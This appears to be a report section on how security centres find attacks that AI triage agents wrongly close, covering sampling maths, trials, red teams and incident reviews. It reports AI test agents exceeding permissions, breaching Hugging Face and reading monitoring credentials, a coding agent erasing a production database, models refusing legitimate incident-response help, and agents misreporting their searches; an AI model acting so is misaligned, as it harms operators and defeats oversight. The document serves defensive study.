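A SOC learns of some of its agent's mistakes without looking for them. Analysts discover false alarms when they open escalated alerts and find nothing wrong, and an employee whose account the agent has locked will call the help desk. But when the agent wrongly closes an alert, no analyst opens it and no employee calls. *AI-led security centres warned over missed threats* (Lagonsin, 2026) quotes Yasir Zahid of the company Secure.com, who describes a false negative as "a silent one" rather than a noisy alert.

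This uneven feedback can make an agent worse over time. In the worked example from the theory section, 1,000 alerts produce 98 false alarms, which analysts have to read, and one missed attack, which they never see. A team that adjusts its agent in response to complaints hears only about the false alarms, which gives it reason to make the agent close more alerts but not fewer. About a quarter of the teams in Bromiley's survey track recall, which would reveal the missed attacks.

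### The 3CX warnings

The 2023 attack on 3CX, which makes business phone software, shows how a real warning can be mistaken for a false alarm. Attackers whom CrowdStrike linked to North Korea had hidden malicious code in updates to 3CX's desktop app. No language model agent was involved, but Vuksan (2026) uses the case in *Faster Isn't the Same as Right* to argue that AI verdicts need stronger evidence.

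On March 22, SentinelOne's security software began detecting and blocking the 3CX desktop app. According to TechTarget's *3CX desktop app compromised, abused in supply chain attack*, customers reported the detections on 3CX's forum, where moderators seemed to attribute them to a SentinelOne error and told customers to contact that company. The security vendor Fortinet reports that many organizations also assumed the detections were false positives and set exceptions for the app.

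In CyberScoop's *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack*, 3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, said antivirus tools flagged its app quite often, so the company didn't take the new warning very seriously. It uploaded the file to VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus engines. None flagged it, and "we just left it at that", Galea said. CrowdStrike publicly reported the attack on March 29. Galea thought hundreds of thousands of people had probably downloaded the infected update by then.

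Both of his reasons would be sound for most alerts. But a clean result for a file only days old is weak evidence, because antivirus companies may not have studied it yet. Huntress' *3CX VoIP Software Compromise* describes code that waited seven days before contacting the attackers' servers, so even a correct search of the network logs during the first week might have found no suspicious connection.

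Security software can draw complaints even when it correctly blocks an attack. In Palo Alto Networks' *The 3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2026), a customer whose phone app the company's product had blocked wrote, "You demolished my call center." The company's researchers needed almost a day to work out why the product had blocked a signed update from a trusted supplier, and some customers overrode the block. Palo Alto Networks tells the story to promote the product. Still, a complaint is evidence only that a block did harm, and a SOC that counted every complaint as a false positive would have recorded this correct block as a mistake.

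Some agents now have Galea's first reason built in. The triage agent that the software company Elastic describes looks up what analysts decided about alerts from the same rule over the past 30 days. If 48 of 50 were false positives, it counts that as evidence that the next alert is one too. This usually helps, but if one of the 48 was really an attack, that mistake makes another more likely. A SOC that discovers it wrongly closed an alert therefore has to correct the old ticket as well as respond to the attack.

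### Re-reviewing closed alerts

The most direct way to find missed attacks is to have analysts investigate a random sample of closed alerts again. If p is the share of closed alerts that are attacks, and c is the chance that a reviewer recognizes one, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of n is

1 − (1 − pc)ⁿ.

This reaches 95% when n is about 3/(pc). The table gives the sample sizes for perfect reviewers and for the two catch rates in Bono's phishing trial, 83% for analysts who did not see the agent's verdict and 54% for those who did.

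| Setting | Closed alerts per missed attack | Perfect reviewers | Verdict hidden (83%) | Verdict shown (54%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's phishing agent | 37 | 110 | 130 | 200 |
| AIDA on its test alerts | 145 | 430 | 520 | 800 |
| Worked example, 2% attacks | 883 | 2,650 | 3,200 | 4,900 |
| Same agent, 0.01% attacks | about 180,000 | 540,000 | 650,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the worked example, 2,650 reviews at $10 each cost $26,500. A SOC with 1,000 alerts a day that re-reviewed 100 closures a week would need half a year to finish them, and by then its agent would have closed about 185 alerts that were real attacks. Random sampling is not feasible at the supercomputing center's base rate.

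Finding one attack also reveals little about how many others there are. If 2,650 perfect reviews find one attack, the 95% confidence interval for the attack rate runs from about one in 100,000 to one in 480. Estimating the rate to within 50% would take about 15 discovered attacks, or some 14,000 reviews.

A SOC can find errors with fewer reviews by looking where they are more common. In the earlier example, the 50 closures that the agent marked as doubtful had a 60% chance of including the missed attack. About 250 reviews of such closures would be enough. But e2e-assure, a company that runs SOCs for its customers, warns that an AI can misread an attack it has never seen and sound as confident as it does on routine cases. A sample of only doubtful closures would leave out such mistakes, so some reviews should stay random.

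An empty search is another sign that an agent may have missed an attack, and it doesn't depend on the agent's confidence. In the benchmark by Tsegai and colleagues, about 18% of the alerts that agents closed after empty searches were attacks, compared with about 9% of the other closed alerts. Sampling closures that followed empty searches more heavily would therefore find more missed attacks per review, but most of the missed attacks were among the other closures.

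The timing of the review matters too. Reviewing the 3CX alerts again on March 24 would probably have repeated the first mistake, while a review on March 30 would have had a week of other people's research to draw on. Waiting gives an intruder more time, so a SOC could delay only checks that take little work, such as automatically looking up every closed alert's files and addresses again a week later.

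Reviewers may also need evidence that the first investigation didn't have. The Hacker News' *One Missed Threat Per Week* (2026) gives a vendor's figures for 82,000 alerts that led to memory scans. The scans found 2,600 active infections, 51% of which the security software had marked as mitigated. A reviewer who only reread the software's record would have thought those infections were resolved. The figures would overstate the usual rate if the vendor mainly scanned machines that looked suspicious.

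### Running the agent beside analysts

During a trial, a SOC can run the agent on every alert while analysts work the same queue without seeing its verdicts, then investigate the alerts on which they disagree. If the agent and analysts have the error rates from the earlier example and their errors are independent, the analysts would escalate about 45 of every 1,000 alerts that the agent had closed, and on average 0.9 of those 45 would be attacks. The SOC would therefore find one missed attack per 50 of these disagreements, compared with one per 883 of the agent's closures.

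Checking the disagreements takes little work, but analysts still have to triage all 1,000 alerts to find them, so the trial saves no labor while it lasts. It also can't reveal attacks that both the analysts and the agent miss, and these may be common.

A trial's length also limits which errors it can reveal. The security company UnderDefense (2026) describes a two-week trial for one customer, covering 12,000 investigations. If 2% of those had been attacks, an agent with 95% recall would have missed about 12, enough to notice, but at a far lower base rate the trial would have contained hardly any attacks. UnderDefense also reports that its system closes at least 95% of investigations as false positives, but that figure measures how much work the system removes, not how many attacks it misses.

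Such a trial measures the agent on the SOC's own systems, which a benchmark can't. According to a Secure.com analysis summarized by Lagonsin, the accuracy of detection tools drops by 45% to 50% when they move from testing to live use. That is a company's estimate and can't be assumed to hold for any particular agent, but the gaps between benchmarks make a large drop plausible.

### Planted attacks and red teams

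A SOC can plant attacks instead of waiting for real ones, which are rare. An agent that misses 5% of attacks has a 95% chance of missing at least one of 59 planted ones. If each took a tester paid $60 an hour one hour to prepare, the 59 attacks would cost about $3,500, compared with $26,500 for the random reviews. The SOC can also measure c, the reviewers' catch rate, by planting the same alerts among those the agent has closed.

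The result applies only to the kinds of attack that someone thought to plant. If the testers copy published examples, the agent may recognize them more easily than a new intrusion. They also have to keep the answers away from the agent and remove the planted alerts from any history it consults later.

Testers can check an agent with faults in its data sources as well as with simulated attacks. D3 Security's *The Agentic SOC That Refuses to Guess* describes how a large US provider that monitors other companies' systems broke an agent's login to the SIEM, and also tested the agent during an outage of the software that watches individual machines. In both cases, a careless agent might find no records and close the alert. D3 reports that its agent never gave a false all-clear and deferred to a person when uncertain. D3 sells the agent, and a handful of faults can't cover all the ways logs go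 missing, but any SOC could repeat the test in an afternoon.

Red-team exercises cover a whole intrusion. The red team records what it did and when, so the SOC can check each step. A step that raised no alert reveals a gap in the detection rules, which sampling closed alerts would never have found. If a step raised an alert and the agent closed it, the agent made the mistake. Two testers working for two weeks at $60 an hour would cost $9,600 and might try only a few routes. Several alerts from one route are not independent tests of the agent.

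Threat hunters also work without alerts. They start from a guess, such as that someone is using a stolen administrator password at night, and search the logs for signs of it. When they find an intruder, they can trace the earlier alerts related to the intrusion that the agent closed.

Decoys, such as fake passwords and fake servers, can continuously reveal intruders whose earlier alerts the agent dismissed, but only if those intruders happen to use them. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a decoy, so any use is a strong sign of an intruder. Writing for the SANS Institute, Rob T. Lee recommends using decoys liberally, partly because AI attackers can't easily tell them from real systems.

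### Incidents and outside warnings

Investigators who trace an intrusion back often find warnings that someone dismissed. After OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face in July 2026, such warnings were found at both companies.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27. Responders traced it to agents in a hacking test, which were using an improvised message board to move through the network. On-call staff decided that the test could continue. A month earlier, an internal team had seen an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet without permission.

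Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes how OpenAI discovered its agents' attack, which peaked between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI to find evidence the following day that its own agents were responsible.

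The people who made the June 27 decision had correctly worked out what the agents were doing but misjudged how much it mattered. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), the security expert Jake Williams calls the failure to add monitoring afterward "nothing short of negligence". Reviews like this one suffer from hindsight because the reviewers know which warning mattered. A fair test of the June decision would also look at similar alerts that turned out to be harmless. Even without hindsight, though, the responders could see that the agents were somewhere they shouldn't have been.

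Hugging Face uses a language model to triage security data, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that correlating signals from this system revealed a compromise. Lee, who co-wrote a review of the incident, reports that the intrusion lasted about four days and that the early probing appeared as low-confidence signals, each too weak to escalate. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several tools, including the SIEM, had produced signals, but the alerts did not get the priority they needed.

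When an attack happens in stages, the low score on each alert may be reasonable by itself, and an analyst who re-reviews the alerts one at a time might close them again. Reviewers looking for such attacks should read all the closed alerts from the same machine or account together.

Reviewing an incident takes a lot of work. This one left more than 17,000 recorded events, and, according to noze, a plain search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Investigators found the rest by reproducing the key the attackers had used to encode them.

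Warnings from outsiders take a SOC almost no effort, but they usually come after the damage has started, and only if an outsider can see the attack. CrowdStrike could see the 3CX attack because the infected app ran on its customers' machines. If an intruder quietly copies files from one company, outsiders may not know until the files turn up somewhere.

### Public cases of agent errors

Hardly any public report from 2025 or 2026 describes a security agent that mistakenly closed an alert about a real attack in a working SOC. The detailed examples come from tests, such as the first run in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*. Most public cases involve errors that somebody was bound to notice.

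A coding agent erased PocketOS's production database during a routine task. IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026) reports an outage of more than 30 hours and attributes it to excessive access and fragile backups. A security agent with permission to isolate servers or delete files could do similar damage, and the people affected would notice just as quickly.

Lee writes that during the incident response at Hugging Face, the team asked leading AI models to help reconstruct the attack, but the models refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The team switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. A refusal in the middle of an incident is a serious failure, but the team knew it had happened.

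Invented evidence was a problem there too, although the attackers' agents produced it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists hallucinated log entries among the signs of an AI-driven attack. Lee describes logs full of the agents' monologues, and benchmark code that looked like rootkits (malware that hides deep in a system). The team could not tell this code from real rootkits, so it rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. A triage agent that reads such logs could repeat a false claim and cite a genuine log entry for it, so checking the citation would not expose the error.

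The shortage of public cases is poor evidence that agents rarely close alerts about real attacks. The victim, the provider running its SOC, the agent's vendor and any outside investigators might each know of such a mistake without publishing it. Breach notification laws mostly concern what the intruder reached and whom that affects, so the victim can comply without mentioning a closed alert. The vendor would lose sales by publishing the mistake, and the provider could lose the customer. Outside investigators work for the victim and usually need its permission to publish.

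A written account can also become evidence in a lawsuit. The Cloud Security Alliance lists liability and legal discovery, in which opponents in court obtain internal documents, among the unresolved questions from the Hugging Face case. Public officials can also force companies to disclose some of these documents. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states have asked it to preserve documents. But those inquiries followed a famous breach, and a wrongly closed alert at an ordinary company is unlikely to prompt an inquiry.

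### Records that make an error traceable

To explain a missed attack, a company needs records from the day the agent closed the alert. The verdict and a summary aren't enough, because they leave out what the agent did not look at.

The record should include the exact text of each search, the period it covered and what it returned. Like AIDA's ledger, it should distinguish a search that matched nothing from one that failed. Otherwise a broken connection to the SIEM looks the same as a network with no matching activity. The results need to be saved because SIEMs delete old logs. If a SOC keeps logs for 90 days and discovers an intrusion after 200, rerunning the query can no longer return what the agent saw.

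The agent should also list the data it lacked. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, a Russian essay on AI investigators, gives the example of a network log that never arrived. Without it, the agent can't know whether a suspicious program contacted an outside server, so it should give the analyst the original records and a list of what it could not establish. Antipov adds that a server whose clock is wrong can lead an agent to assemble a convincing but false sequence of events, so the record needs each log's source and time zone.

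An agent's account of its searches may be wrong. The D3 tests included a query-by-query audit, and D3 reports a 100% match. A SOC can run a similar audit by comparing the searches the agent reports with the SIEM's query log. It should keep that log where the agent can't change it. Axios reports that during the July breach, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring sensors.

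The record should also include the model's exact version, its instructions, and its settings, such as the temperature, which controls how much its answers vary between runs. A vendor can replace the model inside a product without changing the product's name. If a SOC finds that one version wrongly closed a login alert, it needs the version number to find that model's other closures of the same kind. Reviewing those closures can uncover more mistakes with much less work than checking a random sample.

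Finally, the record should link each alert to the wider incident and to any action taken. Antipov points out that closing an alert as false does not finish the investigation, because related events may still need checking. With these links, an analyst who confirms an intrusion on one machine can list every alert the agent closed for that machine and see what evidence the agent had each time.
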